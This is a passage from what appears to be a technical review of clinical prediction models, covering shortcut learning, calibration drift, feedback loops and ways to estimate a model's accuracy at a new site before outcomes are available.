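Sometimes a model relies on a shortcut even though it could score just as well without it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently elsewhere. If one version of the message model relied on symptoms and another relied partly on the footer, both might classify 920 of 1,000 messages correctly, and the clinic could not tell from the score which one it had.

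D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the random numbers used to set their starting parameters for fine-tuning. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that its size alone did not explain the extra variation. Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four camera types in the training data but markedly different calibration on the new one.

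In another experiment, they trained 15 versions of a model that predicts kidney injury, then altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. On the altered records, the models performed worse and their performance varied more. For two versions that differed only in their random starting point, most of the decisions that changed were for different patients or times. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test.

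The same thing happened with BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies to judge how similar two sentences are, and the copies' scores all correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the copies differed widely in how closely they associated occupations with the gender of the people who usually do them, and the correlation between those associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

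These results mean that an external validation applies only to the trained copy tested. If the clinic retrains its model on the same messages and gets the same internal score, the new copy may still perform differently at the second clinic.

### Looking for shortcuts without outside data

If developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can evaluate the model separately on cases with and without it. The footer rule has an AUC of 0.85 on all the test messages, but only 0.5 both among messages with the footer and among those without it. Developers can also alter the suspected feature and see whether the predictions change. This works well for a visible object such as a medical device, but *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) notes that it is hard for the type of scanner or for patient characteristics that affect the whole image.

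Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a method that does not require anyone to guess the shortcut. They randomly shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall distribution of light and dark. If a model trained on shuffled images can still predict the disease, the data probably contain a cue such as a scanner's contrast setting. They then estimated performance elsewhere as follows:

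estimated external AUC = internal AUC − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5

For one large set of chest radiographs, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The actual AUC was 0.73 at one outside source and 0.76 at another. On average across 13 datasets, which also included heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries, internal AUCs were 0.20 too high and the estimates were 0.04 too low.

The average of 0.04 hides some larger errors, because estimates that were too high partly cancel those that were too low. For heart tracings, the estimate was 0.52 and the actual AUC was 0.70. For a model trained on chest radiographs from Stanford, the internal AUC of 0.79 was closer to the outside results (0.77 and 0.76) than the estimate of 0.72. The method also gives the same estimate for every new site, so it cannot show which site will be worse.

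Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling misses any shortcut that leaves the distribution of light and dark unchanged. Disease can also look like a shortcut in this test, since some diseases make an image lighter or darker. A high AUC on shuffled data shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on the original images may rely mostly on the anatomy. The method is therefore better for warning of a possible shortcut than for predicting how a model will perform in deployment.

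Another common safeguard is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, but a map that looks sensible is weak evidence that the prediction is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two models trained on NIH radiographs at the NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether this helped to identify wrong predictions. Adding this measure to the model's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one of the models, predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi.

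### When using a local signal is legitimate

A shortcut provides real information at the site where the model learned it. If the message clinic uses its model only on its own inbox and reception staff keep adding the footer, the model would make more errors by ignoring the footer. Agniel and colleagues likewise conclude that patterns of care can be useful if researchers model them explicitly.

Badgeley and colleagues accept this argument for a model that makes decisions by itself. But they see a problem when a doctor combines the model's score with other information, because the doctor may count the same evidence twice. If the score is high because the scan was a priority order, the doctor should not raise the estimate again because the order was urgent. In a simulation, combining the image model's score with patient data as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86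 for a single model trained on both.

A local signal can also be useless for the patients who most need the model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on later radiographs, but patients still waiting for a diagnosis don't have one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found one model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in those without. Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in a newer model, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, although some of their "no drain" labels were wrong.

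Testing at another hospital may not expose this shortcut, because doctors there use drains too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gave the same warning in 2020 about models that detect COVID-19.

Even within one hospital, practice may be less uniform than it seems. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify with 100% accuracy whether a portable radiograph from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. They discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could gain accuracy by recognising the scanner. That would not help it decide which emergency patients had pneumonia, and the advantage would disappear if the hospital bought the same scanners for both departments.

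## When conditions change over time or in response to the model

A model can become less accurate even at the site where its developers built and tested it, as scanners, treatments and recording habits change and the patient population ages. Using the model can also change the outcomes it predicts, which can make a helpful model look inaccurate or a harmful one look accurate.

### Why predicted risks go wrong while rankings hold

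Calibration drift occurs when a model's predicted risks stop matching the actual risks over time. Suppose a model correctly gives three equal groups of surgical patients a 2%, 10% and 30% risk of death. Over ten years, better care halves every patient's odds of dying, so the true risks are now about 1%, 5% and 18%. The groups are still in the right order and the AUC barely changes, but the model predicts almost twice as many deaths as occur. The ranking would get worse only if some patients' risks had changed much more than others'.

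EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted in this way. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe its results on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| O:E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. Predicted mortality rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on such patients as care improved. Actual mortality fell over the same period. The prevalence correction allows only for that fall, so it would have been too small. By the end, a hospital with average results would have seemed to prevent nearly two-thirds of its expected deaths. EuroSCORE II followed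 in 2012, and researchers have recently developed a third version, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a July 2026 review.

If general improvements in care cause the drift, the average predicted risk should become too high while the calibration slope stays near 1. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, found this pattern in 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five periods, then repeatedly fitted a model to the earlier periods and tested it on the next one. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.80 each time, and the slope was between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the model predicted 44.4% mortality, but 40.5% of patients died.

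The model's weights remained valid even though the association with death changed over time for 22 of 48 patient characteristics. Patients with high blood pressure had lower odds of death than others in the first period (odds ratio 0.85), but not in later ones. The share of patients with a recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, so the diagnosis probably covered a different mix of patients. Only six of the 22 changes remained after adjustment for case mix and for which units contributed data. The number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15, so some of the drift in average risk may also come from a change in which hospitals contributed data.

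### Whether some kinds of model drift less

Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared seven types of model for predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They built each model on admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2003 and tested it on admissions from the following nine years. The AUCs stayed near 0.75, but all seven models overestimated risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model had kept predicting 7.7% on average, its O:E ratio would have ended at 0.81.

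The overestimation grew steadily in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. The overestimation was strongly linked to the fall in kidney injuries, and the differences between model types coincided with changes in how the predictors related to injury.

Other evidence for choosing machine learning over regression is mixed. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), also covers models that predict death within 30 days. Among these, a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting drifted about as little as the random forest.

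Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, found almost the opposite. They trained five types of model on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them on the next 27 months. Calibration declined significantly for every type except logistic regression. AUCs fell for every type, by about 0.01 for the random forest and 0.04 for the neural network. There were only about 70 deaths a month, so each fall has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and most could be due to chance. The test period was also much shorter than nine years, so the average risk had less time to change.

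Dong and colleagues also rank EuroSCORE II far below the other models, based on figures that cannot be right. They report an average calibration error of 36 percentage points for it, which is impossible for a score that predicts an average risk of about 3% when about 3% of patients die.

Some models drift too little to matter. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. Their discrimination, measured by AUC, was stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. However, *Validation is not enough* (July 2026) found that in deployed systems, calibration consistently got worse before discrimination did, and by more. An organisation that tracks only the AUC could therefore miss worsening calibration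 for a long time.

### Updating a model

The two smallest updates keep the old model and adjust its output:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Adjusting the intercept means estimating a and leaving b at 1. Like the prevalence correction, this moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, but the hospital estimates the shift by comparing its patients' outcomes with their predicted risks. This adjustment suits the kind of drift that Liberski and colleagues found. Estimating only one number carries little risk of overfitting, but the estimate is still subject to chance. The standard error of a is at least 1 divided by the square root of the number of events, so even with 100 events, the odds are still uncertain by about 20% in either direction.

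If the hospital also estimates b, the update corrects predicted risks that are too extreme or too moderate. The hospital needs enough events among both low-risk and high-risk patients to see how fast observed risk rises with predicted risk, and a few unusual cases at either end can distort the result. This procedure, also called Platt scaling, works with any model that produces a score, so the message clinic could use it without changing its language model. As long as b is positive, neither update changes the ranking of cases or the AUC.

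A larger update keeps the same predictors but re-estimates their coefficients, giving each a new weight. A common but crude rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per coefficient. EuroSCORE II uses 18 items of information, so a refit would need at least 180 deaths. With fewer deaths, the refitted model may overfit and predict less accurately for the next patients than the old one.

Retraining builds the model again, perhaps with new predictors, and needs the most data. It may be unavoidable if a new test replaces one of the inputs. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* (2022) warns that retraining only on recent cases risks overfitting, because the new dataset is often smaller and the old data go unused. Transfer learning reduces this risk by starting from what the old model has learned. The message clinic could fine-tune its existing model on recent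 messages, but the new version would need its own tests.

The 42 hospitals in Dong and colleagues' data averaged about 21 deaths a year each, so a typical one would need almost five years to collect 100 deaths and nearly nine to collect 180. Estimates that include older cases are more precise, but they describe care that the hospital no longer gives.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a 2022 study of hospital patients with COVID-19, updated its model on the latest 2,000 patients. This window was meant to be large enough for stable estimates but short enough to follow a fast-changing epidemic. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that frequent recalibration did better than other strategies and depended least on the length of the window, which supports starting with small updates such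 as recalibration.

Correcting for prevalence or adjusting the intercept is sometimes not enough. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The predicted risks were too high, by 1.04 in log-odds, and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. The disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the original data (31%), so the prevalence correction would have raised risks that were already too high. Adjusting the intercept would have fixed the average predicted risk but not the slope. With so many patients, the researchers could safely re-estimate the coefficients, which improved calibration.

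### Detecting drift

To detect drift, a hospital stores each prediction, waits for the outcome and tracks the O:E ratio. It then has to decide whether a departure from 1 is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 5% for 1,000 patients a month, or 50 events. Care then improves, and the average falls to 40 events a month. If the predictions were still right, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about 7, so an alarm set two standard deviations below 50 would go off at 36 events or fewer. The alarm has about a 29% chance of detecting the change in any one month. Pooling four months of data raises the chance to about 84%. Pooling for longer reveals smaller changes but delays the response to sudden ones.

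Delayed outcomes add to this wait. If a model predicts death within 28 days, the most recent patients with usable outcomes arrived four weeks ago. For QRISK, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, complete outcomes for people assessed in 2026 will not exist until 2036. QRISK's developers update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021), but each update has to rely partly on people assessed long ago.

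The model's inputs are available immediately, so a hospital can also monitor those. *Validation is not enough* found that missing inputs and late-arriving data often preceded worsening calibration, and were more closely associated with it than changes in patients' demographics were. An alarm based on inputs could therefore give early warning of a broken data feed. It would not have detected the improvement in heart surgery, where patients with the same recorded characteristics became less likely to die.

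The message clinic could get its outcomes within hours if nurses labelled every message. If they labelled only the flagged messages, the clinic could track false alarms but couldn't tell how many urgent messages the model missed. It would also need to label a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate that number.

Many organisations update their models on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for an alarm. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*, for example, describes a hospital mortality model that the US Veterans Affairs system recalibrates every year. Davis and colleagues argue that updates should also respond to periods of rapid drift, which an annual schedule could miss for months.

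### When an alert prevents the outcome

Both monitoring and updating assume that outcomes show whether the predictions were right. This assumption fails when staff act on a prediction and change the outcome.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication and another 900 each have a 5% risk. Before the hospital uses the model, none of them receives preventive treatment. Once it is in use, the model sends an alert for each of the 100 high-risk patients, staff treat them all, and the treatment halves their risk.

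| | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 high-risk patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 low-risk patients | 45 | 45 |
| O:E ratio for high-risk patients | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUC for all 1,000 patients | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The model has helped prevent 20 events, but it now seems to overestimate risk and rank patients less well. If the hospital refits it on these results without accounting for treatment, the new version will assign the high-risk patients a 20% risk. With an alert threshold of 30%, they would no longer trigger alerts. If staff then stopped treating them, 40 would again have the complication, and the O:E ratio would rise to 2.

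Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) warned early on that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They argued that refitting may not be the best response. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 simulation in which using models to guide care often harmed the later performance of those models and of others. For instance, a sepsis alert that prevents deaths changes the outcomes that a separate mortality model is meant to predict.

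A hospital can look for signs of feedback before it refits the model. In the example, the model overestimates risk only for patients who triggered alerts, whereas a general improvement in care would lower the O:E ratio in patients with and without alerts. This pattern doesn't prove feedback, because a new treatment given only to high-risk patients could also produce it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, the model may appear inaccurate because their actions prevented the outcomes it predicted.

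Feedback is a smaller problem for the message clinic if its labels describe the message itself, because a report of chest pain is urgent no matter how quickly a nurse responds. If the clinic instead labeled a message urgent only when an emergency admission followed, a fast response to a flagged message could prevent the admission and make a correct flag look like a false alarm.

### When a harmful model looks accurate

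Feedback can also make predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital uses a model to find the patients likely to live longest and treats only them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

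To see the effect on accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy extends survival only for those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| AUC for predicting survival | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients have died by six months, and the AUC has risen by 0.10 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. Someone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

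Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUC can reflect either benefit or harm to patients, depending on which group's treatment changed. If everyone used to receive treatment and the model withdraws it from patients with a poor prognosis, a higher AUC means that those patients are doing worse. If no one used to receive treatment and the model directs it to high-risk patients, as in the alert example, a lower AUC means that those patients are doing better. The proof covers only a simple case, with a single yes-or-no predictor and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals rarely fit this case exactly, but it is enough to show that a stable or rising AUC does not establish that a model is safe.

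Calibration is also an unreliable guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if the predicted risks are right both before and after deployment, the model has not changed outcomes for any group. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to those whose care changed. The researchers call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which is too strong when treatment has side effects, because a model that spared patients an ineffective treatment would help them without changing their survival.

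Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital with a scarce form of life support, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't receive the life support, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, their predicted chance falls to 0%. Even if the technology improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show the improvement, because none of them are treated with it.

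### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

An ordinary model predicts a patient's risk under the care patients usually receive. A model for prediction under intervention instead estimates the risk under a particular treatment. In the alert example, such a model would give each high-risk patient a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it. If the hospital recorded who received treatment, it could compare the 20 observed events with the 20 predicted for treated patients, giving an O:E ratio of 1.

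One common way to build a risk model is to take the treatment's effect from randomised trials and fit the rest of the model to ordinary patient records. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give wrong predictions when patients return for reassessment. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 has a 20% risk of heart disease, and a drug would cut that risk by a fifth, to 16%, entirely by lowering blood pressure. The patient takes the drug and returns with a pressure of 130. The model counts the benefit twice, once for the drug and once for the lower pressure, and predicts a risk of 12.8% rather than 16%.

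Sperrin and colleagues solve this by still using the blood pressure measured before treatment. That becomes impractical when many treatments affect many predictors, so they also developed a two-part model. The first part, an ordinary prediction model, estimates risk at the first visit. The second part adjusts that estimate for later changes in treatment, blood pressure and other risk factors, using estimates of their causal effects. In the records of 4 million people in Britain, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.1 percentage points for the two-part model, compared with 0.5 for a version that used causal estimates throughout.

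Good calibration on these records does not show that the predictions about treatment are right, because each record shows only what happened under the treatment that person took. The method depends on a correct account of how each treatment affects risk. It also assumes that two treatments with the same effect on blood pressure, for example, reduce heart disease equally through that effect.

A randomised trial can test directly whether using a model improves patients' outcomes. Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both favour trials that randomly assign groups, such as hospital units or clinicians, to work with or without the model. But Balcarcel et al. note that such trials can take several years, during which changes in patients and care may make the model outdated.

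## When accuracy at a new site can be calculated in advance

A site considering a model often has plenty of its own inputs but no outcomes for them. A second clinic, for example, could export thousands of past messages in an afternoon, but its nurses would need far longer to label them as urgent or routine. Under certain conditions, the new site can estimate the model's accuracy before anyone labels a new case, by combining its unlabelled inputs with the original site's test results.

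### Two conditions

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) sets out two conditions, called stability and overlap here, that make it possible to calculate accuracy at a new site in advance. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) relies on the same two conditions.

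Stability means that the outcome depends on the inputs in the same way at both sites. For every input x that occurs at the new site:

P(Y | x, new site) = P(Y | x, old site)

Overlap means that every kind of case at the new site could also have turned up in the old data:

P(x | old site) > 0 whenever P(x | new site) > 0

The clinics can, in principle, check overlap by comparing their inputs, but checking stability requires outcomes from the new site, which they don't have.

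Neither condition requires the model to be correct, since the aim is to measure its errors. But stability rules out both prevalence shift and concept shift, because each changes P(Y | X), so in the example below, half of the messages are urgent at both clinics.

### Reweighting the old test results

Suppose 800 of the first clinic's 1,000 test messages are simple, meaning they are about a single problem, and the other 200 are complex. The model is right on 96% of the simple messages and 76% of the complex ones, or 92% overall. At the second clinic, 40% of messages are simple and 60% are complex.

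The calculation has three steps. The model's accuracy at the new site is its accuracy on each kind of case, averaged over the cases that the site receives:

accuracy at new site = Σ P(x | new) × (accuracy on x at new site)

The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its chance of being right on x depends only on how likely each outcome is. Under stability, that chance is the same at both sites, and the old test results can stand in for the missing ones:

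accuracy at new site = Σ P(x | new) × (accuracy on x at old site)

Overlap then allows a division by P(x | old), which turns the sum into a weighted average over the old test cases:

accuracy at new site = Σ P(x | old) × w(x) × (accuracy on x at old site), where w(x) = P(x | new) / P(x | old)

| Kind of message | Test messages | Classified correctly | Weight | Correct after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
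| Simple | 800 | 768 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 | 384 |
| Complex | 200 | 152 | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | 456 |

The weighted total is 840 out of 1,000, so the second clinic should expect 84% accuracy. The margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points, up from 1.7 for the original score, because the 200 complex messages now carry 60% of the weight.

Most inputs have too many characteristics to calculate P(x | new) and P(x | old) directly. Steingrimsson and colleagues instead get the weights from a classifier that predicts which site an input came from. Suppose the clinics pool the 1,000 test messages with 1,000 from the second clinic and train the classifier on them. Each message's weight is the odds that it came from the second clinic. The pool contains 800 complex messages, 600 of them from the second clinic, so a complex message gets a weight of 600/200, or 3. A simple message gets a weight of 400/800,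 or 0.5. If the two samples differ in size, every weight is off by the same factor, which is easy to correct. The classifier resembles the membership model used to interpret external validations, except that it uses only inputs.

A difference between sites affects overall accuracy only if the model's accuracy varies with the characteristic that differs. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a characteristic a prediction error modifier, and message complexity is one example. If the model were right on 92% of both simple and complex messages, the second clinic could expect 92% accuracy whatever its mix of the two.

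Their simulation shows how much an unadjusted score can mislead even when stability holds. The outcome was a number that became harder to predict as the input x increased, and high values of x were more common at the new site. A correctly specified model had an average squared error of 45.8 there. The unadjusted estimate from the old site's test data was 22.5, less than half the true figure, while the weighted estimate averaged 45.8 over 10,000 runs. The test favoured the weighted estimate, because the classifier that produced the weights had the correct mathematical form.

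The same weights can also help adapt a model to the new site. When Steingrimsson and colleagues fitted a model that was too simple for the data, weighting its training cases reduced its error at the new site from 66.3 to 58.0. Weighting made the correctly specified model very slightly worse.

### Predicting the errors instead

Weighting depends on getting the classifier right. Morrison and colleagues developed an alternative that uses an outcome model, which predicts the size of the original model's error from the inputs. Analysts fit it to the old test results, apply it to each case from the new site and average the predictions. This is usually more precise than weighting because no small group of old cases dominates the result. But an outcome model also makes predictions for cases unlike any in the old data, so a lack of overlap can go unnoticed.

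Their doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches:

estimated error at new site = (average predicted error on new cases) + (weighted average of actual minus predicted error on old cases)

This estimate is correct in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. Suppose the clinic's outcome model ignores complexity and predicts 92% accuracy for every message. That prediction is 4 points too low for simple messages and 16 points too high for complex ones. With the correct weights, the correction is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 16 = −8 points, which brings the estimate to 84%. If the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, the outcome model alone gives 84% and the correction averages zero. If both are wrong, because the outcome model ignores complexity and every weight is 1, the estimate stays at 92%.

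The doubly robust estimate also works better than weighting alone with flexible machine learning methods, which can learn complicated patterns but whose errors shrink slowly as data accumulate. Its remaining error depends roughly on the product of the errors in the two supporting models, which is much smaller than either error when both are small. Its confidence intervals can therefore remain valid when those from weighting alone would not.

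Morrison and colleagues applied all three methods to a model that predicts whether a person will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. The outcomes came from 25,825 people in a large American screening trial, and the researchers used half of these people's records to fit the model. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry criteria. A national health survey included 189 such people but did not follow them up, so nobody knew which of them developed cancer.

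| Method | Estimated Brier score in the target population | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Outcome model | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three scores were much worse than the unadjusted score from the trial. Some of the difference may come from a higher rate of cancer in the target population, which would worsen the Brier score by itself.

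All three methods assume stability, so their agreement does not show that they are right. Morrison and colleagues also divided the trial's own participants into an artificial "old" and "new" population to compare the estimates with actual outcomes. The estimates came close, but the way the participants were divided guaranteed stability.

*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance (2024)* extends this approach to several source studies. This can help with overlap, because kinds of cases missing from one study may be present in another.

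### Kinds of case that nobody has tested

If overlap fails, no weight can make up for the missing cases. Suppose a tenth of the second clinic's messages are of a kind that the first clinic never received, such as messages with photographs attached. The other nine-tenths keep the same mix of simple and complex messages, so the model should be right on 84% of those. On the new kind, it could be right every time or never:

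lowest accuracy = 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 0% = 75.6%

highest accuracy = 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 100% = 85.6%

The range is always as wide as the share of untested cases. Sampling error in the 84% widens it to roughly 72% to 89%.

The clinic could raise the lower limit to 80.6% by assuming that the model is at least 50% accurate on the new kind of message, but that assumption may be wrong. Accuracy would fall below 50% if the model left every message with a photograph unflagged and most of them were urgent. Labelling a sample is a better way to narrow the range. If nurses labelled 100 randomly chosen messages of the new kind, the margin of error for accuracy on that kind would be at most about 10 points. These messages make up a tenth of the total, so they would then add at most about 1 point in either direction to the overall uncertainty.

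Overlap can also exist but rest on too few examples to give a reliable estimate. If the test set contained only five messages of a kind that makes up 10% of the second clinic's inbox, each would have a weight of 20, and a single error among them would lower the estimated accuracy by 2 points.

### How wrong the estimate could be

Stability cannot be tested without new outcomes, but analysts can calculate how much the result would change if it failed by a given amount. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, do this with a single number, η (eta). For a yes-or-no outcome, their formula is:

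odds of the outcome at the new site, given x = e^η × odds at the old site, given x

If η is 0, stability holds. If e^η is 1.5, a message that had a 50% chance of being urgent at the first clinic has a 60% chance at the second. Analysts repeat the calculation for a range of η values to see how much the estimate changes.

The table does this for 1,000 messages at the second clinic, assuming that the number of urgent messages the model misses equals the number of routine messages it wrongly flags, among simple messages and among complex ones separately. The last two rows go beyond the published method by changing the odds in opposite directions for flagged and unflagged messages.

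| Odds of urgency for the same text | Accuracy | Urgent messages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same at both clinics | 84% | 80 | 80 |
| 1.5 times higher for all messages | 83% | 108 | 58 |
| 1.5 times lower for all messages | 83% | 58 | 108 |
| Lower for flagged messages, higher for unflagged | 78% | 108 | 108 |
| Higher for flagged messages, lower for unflagged | 88% | 58 | 58 |

Raising the odds that each message is urgent hardly changes the accuracy, because more of the flags are correct but more of the unflagged messages are urgent. The number of missed urgent messages rises by a third, which is more serious, and a clinic that tracked only accuracy would overlook it. Accuracy changes much more if the violation makes errors more common among both flagged and unflagged messages. That could happen if the second clinic's nurses judged urgency by different signs from those the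 model learned.

Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing a plausible range for η based on what is already known about how common the outcome is at the new site. If the second clinic's nurses are confident that between 45% and 55% of messages are urgent, and the odds change by the same factor for every message, they can be at most about 1.5 times higher or lower. But this check would not detect the changes in the last two rows, where exactly half of the messages are still urgent.

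Their example is a model of death within ten years of coronary surgery. They built and tested it on patients who had declined to join a trial, 18.6% of whom died, and estimated its Brier score for patients in the trial. They varied the assumed death rate in the trial from half that figure to double it, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by 0.39 to 3.5. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Much of this range comes from the death rate, since a model that gave every patient the true average risk would score 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. Still, a hospital that knew the death rate only to within a factor of two would learn little about the model from such an estimate.

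### Marking what differs between sites

Sensitivity analysis shows what happens if stability fails, but not how likely that is. To judge that, analysts need to know why the sites differ. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed the selection diagram to set out that knowledge.

Analysts draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, then add a square pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two sites. Leaving out a square means assuming that the same process produces that variable at both sites. If the measured variables block every path from the squares to the outcome, the relationship between those variables and the outcome carries over, and the analysts only have to reweight for their mix at the new site. If every variable has a square, the analysts have no reason to believe that the sites share anything, and nothing carries over.

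Pearl and Bareinboim show why researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether a result applies at a new site. Suppose researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its average effect in New York. The effect depends on age, which they did not record, but they did record language skill, which tends to rise with age. Language skill is higher in New York. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but acquire the skill earlier, but not if they are older. The recorded data could be identical in both cases.

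Their paper is mainly about treatment effects, but they note that the method can also transfer statistical findings between observational studies. For the message clinics, suppose that a patient's age affects which health problem they have, and that the problem determines what they write. Age and the problem together determine whether the message is urgent. The result then depends on where the squares go.

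| What differs between the clinics | Does accuracy for a given text carry over? |
|---|---|
| Patients' ages, which both clinics record | Yes, if the clinics compare messages by text and age together |
| Patients' ages, which neither clinic records | Not reliably, because dizziness may be more urgent in an older patient |
| How patients describe the same problem | Not reliably, because the same words may now refer to a different problem |
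| The rules that nurses use to label messages | No, because the outcome itself has changed |

Even if the model doesn't use the patient's age, the clinics need it to calculate the weights. Steingrimsson and colleagues similarly noted in 2021 that stability may require many more variables than the model uses.

A selection diagram is only as reliable as the knowledge used to draw it. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that analysts must know enough about two populations to identify where they may differ. They also remark that researchers prefer to list threats to a result rather than state the assumptions that would justify using it elsewhere, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. For a clinic, that criticism is a good reason to draw the diagram, because a nurse who has worked at both sites can point out that the labelling rules are different.

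### When the new site shares only averages

The methods so far need individual records from the new site, but privacy rules often prevent the site from sharing them. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover proposed using summary statistics instead, because these are easier to share and may already be in published studies.

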